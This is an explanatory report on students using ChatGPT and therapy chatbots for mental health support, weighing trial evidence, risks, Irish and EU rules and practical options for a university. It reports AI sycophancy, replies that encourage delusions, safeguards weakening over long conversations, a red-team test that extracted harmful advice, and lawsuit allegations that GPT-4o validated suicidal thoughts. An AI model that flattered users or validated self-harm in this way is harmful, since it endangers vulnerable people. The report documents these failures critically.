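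National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists three reasons the researchers suggested for the result: Therabot draws on established psychotherapies, people could use it at any time, and generative AI allowed natural, personal conversation. ChatGPT is also available at any time and allows natural, personal conversation, but it does not draw on established psychotherapies, and it lacks the staff who monitored Therabot's conversations during the trial and could step in.

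Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can make the treatment look better than it is. Suppose people start with an average depression score of 15. After a month, those using a chatbot average 10. People offered no treatment average 12, because low moods often pass and some people see a GP or start running. People on a waiting list average 14, because they expect treatment soon and put off doing anything else. A trial that compared the chatbot with the waiting list would report a benefit of four points, but the benefit over being offered no treatment is only two.

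Expectations may also explain some of the difference in reported symptoms between people given a new app and people on a waiting list. Both groups rate their own symptoms, and their answers may be influenced by knowing that they have received nothing or that the researchers hope the app will work.

An older trial with students used a tougher comparison. In 2017, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave half of 70 young adults from a university community a chatbot called Woebot, which mostly used prewritten replies, and gave the other half an e-book about depression in college students. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, but anxiety had fallen in both groups. The e-book may have reduced anxiety as much as Woebot did, which a comparison with a waiting list would not have shown. About 17% of participants dropped out.

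Reviews that pool many trials have often mixed these comparisons. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to separate them in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review limited to university students. Reviews have also mixed old and new technology. A 2025 review of chatbots for young people included only three studies of generative ones, so its overall result is mainly about programs that work very differently from ChatGPT.

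The newest student trials also test purpose-built programs. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models in virtual CBT for university students’ academic anxiety*, tested a virtual-reality system with 60 students. The system delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, added a chatbot to group CBT. Both trials are relevant to a counselling manager thinking of buying such a program, but they have little bearing on students who take their worries to ChatGPT.

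### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot and nothing

The trial most relevant to Galway is Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026). *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* randomly assigned 147 English-speaking adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group of 44 was to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, a therapy chatbot that helps people find small steps towards solving a problem. Another 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, each at least ten minutes long, about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 received nothing, and the researchers asked them not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

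The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores varied at the start. The brackets show the range within the margin of error, and a range that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | ChatMind compared with nothing | ChatGPT compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) |
| Anxiety | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) |
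| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) |
| Wellbeing (higher is better) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) |

On the 27-point scale for depressive symptoms, the ChatGPT group improved 2.5 points more than the group given nothing. Kuta and colleagues note that a patient would typically need a change of about 3.3 points to notice a worthwhile difference. The effect on depression is therefore probably real but small. There is no good evidence that either chatbot helped people function better day to day.

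Even "probably real" may be too strong for the ChatGPT result. The researchers had not planned a formal test of ChatGPT against nothing, and they did not adjust the comparison for the number of outcomes they examined. The result for depression had a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 50. A simple correction for four outcomes would require a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05/4), which this result does not meet.

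Drop-out is a bigger problem, because only 36 of the 60 people in the ChatGPT group (60%) filled in the final questionnaire. Retention was about the same in the other two groups. If the 2.5-point benefit holds for those who stayed, and those who left did not benefit, the average benefit across the group would be 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 points. People who liked AI at the start were more likely to stay, so the final results may over-represent people whom a chatbot suits.

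The trial also doesn't show that ChatGPT works as well as a therapy chatbot. It found almost no difference in depressive symptoms between the two, but the range ran from −0.46 to 0.39, so either could be considerably better. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, so ChatMind may have been the better program despite the similar results.

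The participants were not much like Galway's students. Their average age was 38, and the researchers excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition. They recruited partly through a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company, so many participants were already interested in this kind of help. The participants who used ChatGPT mostly used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released newer models that might do better or worse.

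### How a chatbot can do damage

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not, and it comes from training. Once a language model can write fluently, its makers ask people to compare pairs of replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Because people like hearing that they are right, they choose agreeable replies slightly more often than they should, and over many thousands of comparisons the model learns to produce such replies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

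In an invented example, a student writes that her two flatmates went to the cinema without her, so they obviously want her to move out. A sycophantic chatbot might reply, "That sounds so hurtful. You deserve people who include you." She writes that she is going to stop eating dinner with them, and the chatbot praises her for setting a boundary. Both replies are kind, but neither tests her assumption that the flatmates dislike her. A friend might have asked whether they knew she was free that evening. By the end of the week she is eating alone, and the flatmates, who had thought she was in the library when they went out, wonder what they did wrong.

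Some agreement is useful, and counsellors also begin by showing that they have understood. But a counsellor who thinks a client has misread a situation can wait for the right moment to say so, perhaps in the third session. A chatbot has no plan for raising a disagreement later unless its makers build one in.

A chatbot can also miss warning signs because it works from text and cannot see that someone has stopped washing or is close to tears. Hints in the text are weak evidence too. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms used ChatGPT more for support and wrote more about loneliness, with a pronounced late-night pattern. Yet given one person with such symptoms and one without, the researchers'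 method for predicting symptoms from language alone would pick the right one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

ChatGPT did not direct the more depressed group to professionals more often than the others. This is one of the more worrying findings about general-purpose chatbots because it comes from real conversations. But a moderately depressed person who asks how to apologise to a sister doesn't necessarily need the number of a counselling service, so this finding doesn't show how many people ChatGPT failed.

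Catching rare emergencies is hard even for a good detector. Suppose 150 out of 100,000 users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people in crisis, miss 15, and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms would be real. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more emergencies.

False alarms also have a downside. A student who is only venting and gets a helpline number in reply may feel dismissed and say less next time. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection in its title.

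Safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. At the first message, there is little text to counteract the model's safety training. After 200 messages, the model's replies are based mostly on the user's account of events and its own earlier replies, and a hopeless conversation is likely to continue with more hopelessness. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade in long ones. Most of the Belgian students who used chatbots for support kept their conversations under 15 minutes, so this is probably a danger mainly for a small group of heavy users.

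Dependence is harder to study, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to address this problem with a four-week randomised study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

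People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this finding cannot show whether heavy use caused these differences. They did assign conversation topics, and personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

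Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. It gives a university some reason to worry about students who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day, but very little to worry about those who ask it for advice on a bad evening.

Finally, a chatbot may delay proper care. If a late-night conversation eases a panic attack, a student may feel well enough not to email the counselling service. That decision may be sensible each time, but if the pattern repeats, the student could go months without an assessment. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is. The American student data suggest the opposite, since anxious students who used AI for their health were more likely to be getting professional help as well. But those data don't establish whether some of them would have sought help sooner without AI.

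### Tests of how chatbots respond to distress

Researchers can also send a chatbot difficult messages and grade the replies. In a 2025 study, researchers put questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The programs generally declined to answer the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. One of the researchers, Dr. Ateev Mehrotra, complained to Fortune (2025) that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline. A clinician who hears the same questions has a responsibility to act, and can have someone held for their own safety.

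That study used only single questions, so it could not have detected the problem of long conversations. Researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and obtained harmful advice from ChatGPT. An adversarial test like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They found that some replies encouraged delusional thinking, which they attributed to sycophancy, and concluded that such models should not replace therapists. Few students are asking for a replacement, but a program that goes along with a delusion is dangerous even if the user doesn't consider it a therapist.

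OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer models handle conversations about self-harm and suicide better. In October 2025, the company graded GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind. The updated model's replies met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in everyday use should be well below 9%. But OpenAI also wrote the standard and built the test, and a reply can meet the standard without helping the person who reads it.

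All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. A more useful test would run a current model through conversations of a hundred messages or more. Simulated users make that possible without putting anyone at risk. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) used them to examine a therapy chatbot based on GPT-4o. But simulated users can't get better or worse, so these tests measure the quality of the replies, not their effect on people.

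### How common crises and serious harm are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% was about 560,000.

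If Galway's 12,000 supposed users resembled ChatGPT's users in general, about 18 would have a conversation with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The real number could be higher, because people who ask AI about their mental health are more likely to be struggling than other users. It could also be lower, since many of the 12,000 may ask only once or twice a year. OpenAI warned that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are rare.

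OpenAI's figures are for people in crisis, so they can't be used to show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of the 1.2 million may have called a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it, and others may have come away more determined to die.

The trials can't fill this gap. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but their group was too small for this to be strong reassurance. If a fraction p of users suffer serious harm, the chance that none of n participants does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on p of 3/n. For the 60 people in the ChatGPT group, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from none to 600 of Galway's 12,000 users suffering serious harm.

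The true rate is probably far below 5%, but a trial would need about 3,000 chatbot users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 1,000. It would need many more to tell whether the harm was more common than among people without a chatbot. The researchers could also have missed an incident among the 24 of the 60 participants who never returned the final questionnaire.

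### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company.

The complaint, as summarised by the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him specific instructions. The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). If that is right, the failure was partly in deciding how to respond once the danger was detected, and better detection would not have prevented it.

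OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had said he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI says the complaint quotes only selected parts of the conversations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has given the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check which side describes the conversations more fairly.

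Both accounts could be true, since ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and also discouraged him from talking to his mother. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that the conversations caused his death, but people with that history also most need the safeguards to work.

These claims have not yet gone to trial. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers the Raine case and similar ones. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims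 multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years.

One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service and therefore falls outside product liability law, which is stricter. The families say ChatGPT was defective because OpenAI designed it for emotional intimacy at the expense of safety. A ruling on this would not show how many users come to harm.

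Eight US state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to build dependency. These too are allegations. The behaviour alone does not prove the intention, because training on people's preferences can produce sycophancy without anyone wanting it.

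The growing number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how much harm chatbots do. Law firms are looking for clients, and Edelson offers readers a free review in its summary of its cases. But most people harmed by a chatbot would never sue, and a family may never see the conversations.

### When the alternative is no help at all

Defenders of chatbots argue that critics compare them with a good therapist, when many users would otherwise have nobody. This argument has a lot of truth to it. The study *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* cites an estimate that 60% of people with depression worldwide receive no formal treatment. Nearly three-quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment during the trial, according to *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care* in The Brighter Side of News.

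The trial by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to testing this argument directly, and its results give some support. People who talked to ChatGPT had slightly fewer depressive symptoms after three weeks than people who received nothing. However, everyone in the trial got access to ChatMind once it ended, so the people who received nothing were in effect on a short waiting list, and the true advantage over no help may be smaller.

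Kuta and colleagues point out that the effect is similar in size to the effects of psychotherapy for depression. This does not show that ChatGPT is as good as a counsellor, because nobody in the trial saw a therapist and the psychotherapy figures come from other trials with different patients and comparison groups.

Galway's students can often get counselling instead of using a chatbot, because it is free and the wait is usually short. Whether chatbots do good overall depends partly on how many students use one instead of counselling. In an invented example, counselling improves a student's depression score by 5 points and ChatGPT improves it by 2.5. A student who would otherwise have had no help gains 2.5 points from ChatGPT, while one who skips counselling for it ends up 2.5 points worse off than with counselling. The average effect is then negative only if more than half of users skip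 counselling.

That seems unlikely, because the service sees about 2,000 students a year and SIN's figure implies 12,000 AI users. So the average student who uses a chatbot for low mood may well be slightly better off. But in an average, small improvements for many people can offset large losses for a few. The students harmed by skipping counselling are probably among the most unwell, so a counselling manager has good reason to care more about them than about the average.

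About a quarter of AMLÉ's respondents would not attend counselling even if they were struggling. For them, comparing a chatbot with no professional help is realistic. Most would still have friends, though, and no trial has compared talking to ChatGPT with talking to a friend.

The evidence is thinnest for students who are suicidal. Kuta and colleagues studied people outside psychiatric treatment, and it would be hard to justify a trial that left a comparison group of suicidal people with no help. Studies of people who turned to a chatbot while suicidal, such as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), can describe their experience but can't show what would have happened to them without it. Researchers could learn more by comparing ChatGPT with a helpline or a same-day appointment, while making sure everyone in the study could reach a person.

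## What a university, a students' union and a student can do

Most of the useful steps are cheap and would be worth taking whether the true share of AI users at Galway is 25% or 60%. The main exception is buying a chatbot for students, which costs a lot and adds less if most students already use one.

### Asking about AI at counselling intake

According to the University of Bath, Jeffrey Lambert, who led the Bath study, argues that universities need to understand how students use these tools instead of ignoring them. Galway's counsellors could start by asking their own clients how they use AI. *Can AI be your therapist?* (Liang, 2026) cites an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists, in which 77% had spoken with patients who used AI for mental health support, diagnosis or conversation, and 39% had patients who had used it to diagnose themselves. Each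 psychologist sees many patients, so these figures don't show what share of patients use AI in these ways.

The counselling service could ask about AI use on its registration form or leave the question to the counsellor. The form would let the service track reported use from year to year, based on about 2,000 students. But a student who has used AI may tick "no" rather than tell a stranger. A counsellor who asks "Have you tried talking to ChatGPT about this, and did it help?" also learns what advice the student has already had. Doing both would take perhaps two minutes per student.

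If only 5% of students tick "yes" on the form but counsellors hear about ChatGPT every day, the form isn't working. If students also stop mentioning it to counsellors, the counsellors may sound disapproving.

### Guidance for students and staff

In June 2026, the University of Edinburgh published guidance that Galway could adapt. The university recommends contacting a professional first, but accepts that some students will use AI anyway. It suggests fairly safe uses, such as tracking moods or working out what to say to a counsellor. It also gives students questions to ask about any chatbot, including whether clinicians have tested it, whether that testing continues, and how long the company keeps their data.

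Edinburgh's most useful advice is for support staff to consider why a student prefers AI, explain the risks kindly and offer human help alongside it. Edinburgh also tells them not to suggest that the student stop using AI immediately.

Edinburgh's approach seems better for everyday stress than telling students not to use chatbots for their mental health at all. Maxine Walsh, a psychotherapist, takes the stricter position in The Journal's *Warnings issued against using AI as therapy*. A flat rule is easy to remember, and it is the right one for a crisis. But a student who has already found ChatGPT helpful before a presentation will probably ignore the rule, and may then hide the habit from a counsellor.

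Galway should change two things in Edinburgh's advice before copying it. Edinburgh tells students that the more information they put in a request the better, but also warns that chats are not necessarily private. A student could take the first point as a reason to type in a whole medical history. Edinburgh also suggests telling the chatbot to use only NHS-approved information, though it concedes that misinformation is still possible. That instruction may make a wrong answer more convincing.

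Guidance often fails because readers can't find the important part. The university could hand the page to ten students and time how long each takes to find a crisis number.

### More contact with people

In HEPI's *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026), Kieran Phelan, a geographer and senior tutor at the University of Nottingham, argues that universities have to "rediscover how to be human". Phelan thinks recorded lectures, anonymous mass teaching and the loss of social spaces have made it harder to form friendships on campus. Demand for support has also outgrown the services, and students who can't get help from the university keep looking for it online, where the university can't see them.

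This is a good argument for human contact, but it explains chatbot use at Galway less well. Phelan cites HEPI's finding that about 15% of UK students use AI for companionship, advice or loneliness, which is a quarter of SIN's figure. Gaps in care probably explain only a minority of Galway's users, so more contact might not change their number much. It would still help students who have nobody to talk to.

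The university would have to choose between contacting every student and contacting only those who seem to be struggling. Giving each of 20,000 students two 15-minute meetings a year with a tutor would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. Inviting only students who have stopped attending would take far less time, but they might see the invitation as a reprimand. Under either plan, it would be a warning sign if most of the students who turned up were already doing well.

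Seeing the same counsellor each time may matter as much as the amount of contact. *Universities must respond to students' emotional reliance on AI* (Piotrowska, 2025) describes a student who felt that ChatGPT understood him better than his therapist did because it remembered his problems and stories better. This is only one anecdote, but a university could book returning students with the same counsellor at little cost.

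### Cara, and whether to offer a chatbot

Cara, a student-services chatbot that the University of Galway created with the local company Galvia, had answered over 30,000 queries when Galway Bay FM published *University of Galway nominated for prestigious UK award for AI Assistant*. Students asked it about things like lost ID cards and how to book a counselling appointment. Cara won a Times Higher Education award in 2023.

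It is unclear whether Cara still runs. The University of Galway (2024) described it in slides from October 2024 as answering questions about day-to-day student life, and there is no evidence of it with a later date. Anyone who plans to build on it would need to check first.

Cara answered enquiries, but the university also used it in campaigns to "check in" with students, as University of Galway's *Supporting Student Health & Wellbeing via Effective Student Engagement & Communications* describes. The university has also said that it gathers data to identify and support students at risk. A check-in could reach someone who would never email a counsellor. But a student who asks about a lost card presumably doesn't expect to be assessed for risk, so the university should explain any such assessment before the student's first question.

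Silicon Republic's *How an AI chatbot called Cara is helping student services in Galway* (2023) reports that staff had to deal with fewer than 10% of the questions. That low rate is a success for questions about ID cards but would be a serious failure for messages such as "I can't cope", so the university should count referrals for distress separately.

Offering a therapy chatbot would be a much bigger step than running Cara. It would give the university some control over the program and might reach some students who would refuse counselling. If Galway only points students to human help, it avoids the cost of a therapy chatbot and the responsibility for its replies, but students who want a chatbot are left to use ChatGPT.

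### A worked example: sessions or a licence

Suppose a counselling manager has €60,000 for one academic year. The prices, take-up figures and benefits below are invented, but the five sessions per student match the average in the University of Limerick's *Annual Reports*, and the chatbot's benefit and completion rate are close to those in the trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT.

| | More counselling | Licensed chatbot |
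|---|---|---|
| Cost | €60 per session | €50,000 licence, plus €10,000 for staff to answer alerts |
| What the money buys | 1,000 sessions | Access for all 20,000 students |
| Students who complete it | 200, at five sessions each | 400 (1,000 try it and 40% finish) |
| Average improvement in depression score | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Total improvement | 1,000 points | 1,000 points |
| Share who would have got similar help anyway | 25% | 50% |
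| Improvement the money adds | 750 points | 500 points |

The options come out equal until the manager considers what the students would have done without them. Some of the counselled students would have found another counsellor. Half of the chatbot's users would have asked ChatGPT, which the example assumes would have helped them just as much. Taking this into account, more counselling sessions are the better buy.

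The chatbot would close the gap with a fairly small change, for example if 1,500 students tried it instead of 1,000, or if only a quarter of its users would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

The true figure at Galway therefore affects whether a licensed chatbot is worth buying. If almost 60% of students already ask AI about their mental health, the share is probably even higher among those willing to try a licensed chatbot, so the licence would add less. The best remaining argument for it would be safety. A chatbot that alerts staff might catch an emergency they would never hear about if the student used ChatGPT, but only if the students most at risk switch to it.

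A manager who puts the most unwell students first would lean further towards sessions, perhaps concentrated in the weeks before exams.

The manager should decide in advance what would count as failure. If the wait before the summer exams is as long as last year's, the extra sessions have not relieved the pressure. The chatbot may be failing if few students have taken it up after eight weeks, or if most of its users are already in counselling. Its contract should let the university leave after one semester.

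### Who responds in a crisis

AMLÉ's *Mental Health Strategy* (2026) reports that campus counsellors across the country saw 14,505 students in 2024–25 and held 2,118 crisis appointments. If Galway's roughly 2,000 clients need crisis appointments at the same rate, its service handles about 290 a year, or nearly six a week. But the office is closed for more than three-quarters of the week, and crises also happen at night.

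The university could put its own staff on call or send students to national helplines. On-call staff might know the student, but they would have to cover over 100 hours a week. The helplines are already open and staffed by trained people, but the counselling service may never learn that its client had a terrible night. A sensible compromise would be to send students to helplines at night and give them a simple way to request a call from a counsellor the next morning.

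Any form, inbox or chatbot that invites students to say how they feel needs a named person who reads the replies, and a notice of that person's working hours. Once a semester, the university could send a test message outside office hours to check how long a real one would go unnoticed.

### The rules in Ireland and the EU

CORU, which regulates health and social care professionals in Ireland, "strongly advises" people to get therapy only from a qualified professional. Its chief executive, Claire O'Cleary, told The Journal that chatbots are not designed to replace therapy or a registered practitioner's judgement and accountability. The Irish Farmers Journal carried the same warning. CORU's statement is advice to the public, so a student who uses ChatGPT for mental health support breaks no rule.

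The College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, IACP and the Psychological Society of Ireland want the law to go further. Their *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI 'therapy'* (2026) points out that AI has no legal or ethical obligation to alert anyone to a risk, and warns that it may confirm a user's delusions. The bodies' members would lose work if people replaced them with chatbots, but that doesn't make the concerns wrong. A university that signs a three-year licence should make sure it can cancel if the government agrees with them.

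The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public health services, is more optimistic about technology in general. Its *Digital Mental Health Strategy 2026-2030* (2026) presents digital tools as a way to extend access and choice. The Department of Health's advice is more useful to a student choosing an app. It told The Journal that tools without clinical validation carry risks, and that digital tools can meet some people's needs but do not replace professional therapy.

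In 2026 HIQA, the authority that sets standards for health and social care, published Ireland's first national guidance on AI in those services. HIQA asks for clear lines of accountability wherever a service uses AI. A campus counselling service could apply this to any AI it uses for emails and notes. In HSE's *Responses to parliamentary questions* (2026), the TD Sorca Clarke asks whether any HSE-funded mental health service uses AI-generated content in its responses to service users. Galway's counsellors could answer the same question about their own service in one sentence on their web page.

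The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health information extra protection, and an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use it, such as explicit consent. This would cover a "yes" to the intake question about AI and a chatbot's record of a student's low moods. Before buying a chatbot, the university should assess the risks to students' data and settle in the contract who can read conversations, where the company stores them, and whether it may train its models on them. The GDPR also gives students the right to ask a chatbot company for a copy of their data.

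The EU AI Act adds duties, mostly for the companies that make AI systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left in place the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

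| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of generative AI already on sale before August must mark its output as AI-generated |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI built into products |
| 2 August 2030 | Date that Cooley gives for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

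A wellbeing chatbot isn't automatically high-risk under the EU AI Act. One that a company sells as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, and could then come under the rules for products. The Act also bans AI that infers students' emotions from their voices or faces in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so a university considering a voice chatbot should ask whether it infers emotions.

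### What the students' union can do

The union's strongest argument for shorter waits is staffing. AMLÉ cites an international guideline of one full-time professional for every 1,000 to 1,500 students, while the Irish figure for 2024–25 was one for every 1,947. For Galway's 20,000 students, the guideline would mean 13 to 20 staff, compared with about 10 at the national average. The union should first ask the university how many it employs.

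The students' union at Trinity College Dublin analysed counselling data and found that waits peaked around exams in 2021–22, according to The University Times. Galway's union could do the same by asking for waits by week, the number of sessions per student, and the number of students who left the waiting list without being seen.

The union needs all three because a service can shorten its wait by giving each student fewer sessions, so a campaign focused only on the average wait might lead to a worse service. The union could also press for smaller changes, such as giving students more than 24 hours to accept an appointment.

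Some obstacles can be removed without funding. In AMLÉ's 2019 study, almost a quarter of students thought they needed a GP's referral to see a campus counsellor. A poster reading "No referral needed" would correct that belief. The union should also ring every number it publishes. University of Galway Students' Union's *Mental Health Supports* lists an 1890 number for the LGBT Ireland helpline, although Ireland withdrew that prefix in 2022.

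Wonkhe's *One in six students use AI for comfort* (2026) covers what students' unions can do about students who use AI for company. One possibility is peer support, which AMLÉ plans to test in a pilot study along with social prescribing (connecting people with activities such as a choir or a running club). AMLÉ also provides training in suicide prevention.

One-to-one listening by trained volunteers suits a student who wants to talk, but volunteers may face problems far beyond their training. Group activities are safer and easier to run, though a very lonely student may not dare to come alone. The union could start with activities and pair each newcomer with a volunteer who meets them at the door. The scheme needs to change if volunteers are answering distressed messages at midnight or if the same 20 confident people attend everything.

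The union can also campaign with the HEA's (2026) revised national framework for student mental health and suicide prevention, which now recommends 20 actions to colleges, each with ways to monitor progress. The Irish Times' *Mental health of students must be prioritised across campus under new framework* (2026) reports that the framework includes a commitment to build wellbeing into the whole campus. The union could ask the university to report each year which actions it has taken.

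### Monitoring use, and the national database

The union could monitor AI use by running a random-sample survey with the same questions each year, or by relying on data that counsellors collect anyway. Casey (2026), in *Database on mental health issues affecting students*, reports that a national database of the problems students bring to campus counselling services will launch in 2027, so that services can identify trends and emerging needs.

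The database will probably not record AI use at first. The *SCS Database documents* from 3Set, the project that designed it, list students' demographic details, the issues they present with, the sessions they attend and their answers to psychological tests, but not AI use. A student who talks to ChatGPT every night would be recorded under an issue such as anxiety or loneliness.

A steering committee regularly reviews the list and can recommend additions. AMLÉ or the counsellors could propose a yes-or-no question about AI use in the past month. The question would be most useful if colleges adopted it together, since Galway and Dublin could then compare their answers.

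Even with that question, the database could not be used to check SIN's figure, because it covers only students who go to counselling, are at least 18 and agree to share their data. SETU's *National Student Counselling Services Database* shows how one college asks for that agreement and promises that researchers cannot identify anyone. A student journalist who wants Galway's results from the database would have to send a Freedom of Information request to the university, because 3Set limits such requests to national statistics.

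### What a student can do

A student deciding whether to ask a chatbot can consider what would happen if the answer were wrong. Bad advice about medication could cause serious harm, unlike a bad opening line for an email.

| Use | Risk | A safer way |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a service | Low, though details may be out of date | Check the service's own page |
| Preparing for an appointment | Low | Turn rough notes into a one-page list, without names |
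| Wording a difficult message | Fairly low, but the chatbot has only one side of the story | Ask how the other person might see it, or show a friend |
| Getting a diagnosis | High; Edinburgh warns that chatbots overdiagnose | Take a list of symptoms to a GP |
| Starting, stopping or changing medication | High | Ask a pharmacist or GP |
| Thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Highest | Contact a person immediately |

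Repeated reassurance is a less obvious risk. Natalia Putrino, a psychologist, told The Journal that a chatbot that never challenges a person's thinking can be unhelpful for someone with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A student who asks a chatbot ten times whether a headache is a tumour may feel better for a few minutes after each answer but be more worried by the end of the week.

spunout's *Things to consider before using AI chatbots for your mental health*, from an Irish youth information service, warns that companies may store or review conversations. Students should leave out their full name, student number, address and photographs of prescriptions. They should also leave out anything that identifies a friend, who has not agreed to any of this. Even then the conversation isn't anonymous, because the account is usually linked to an email address or phone number.

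No validated test shows when chatbot use has become a problem, but some changes are worth taking seriously:

- The student cancels plans in order to keep chatting, or regularly loses sleep over it.
- They have stopped telling friends things that they now tell only the chatbot.
- They keep putting off an email to the counselling service because the last conversation helped a bit.
- They feel worse after long conversations but go back anyway.

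Telling one person about the conversations is a good first step. A student who recognises several of these signs should also email the counselling service, even if the problem seems too small for counselling.

### Crisis contacts

A chatbot can't send help. These services in Ireland can be reached by phone or text:

- **Immediate danger:** call 999 or 112, or go to the nearest emergency department.
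- **Text About It:** text SPUNOUT to 50808, free, at any hour. Customers of 48 or An Post can text HELLO to 086 1800 280 at standard rates.
- **Samaritans:** call 116 123 at any hour.
- **Pieta, for suicide and self-harm:** call 1800 247 247, or text HELP to 51444.
- **University of Galway Student Health Unit:** call 091 492 604. The counselling service also offers same-day appointments in a crisis.

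The emergency and Text About It details come from spunout, which runs the text line. The University of Galway Students' Union and The Journal give the same numbers for Samaritans and Pieta, and the Student Health Unit's number comes from the union's list.
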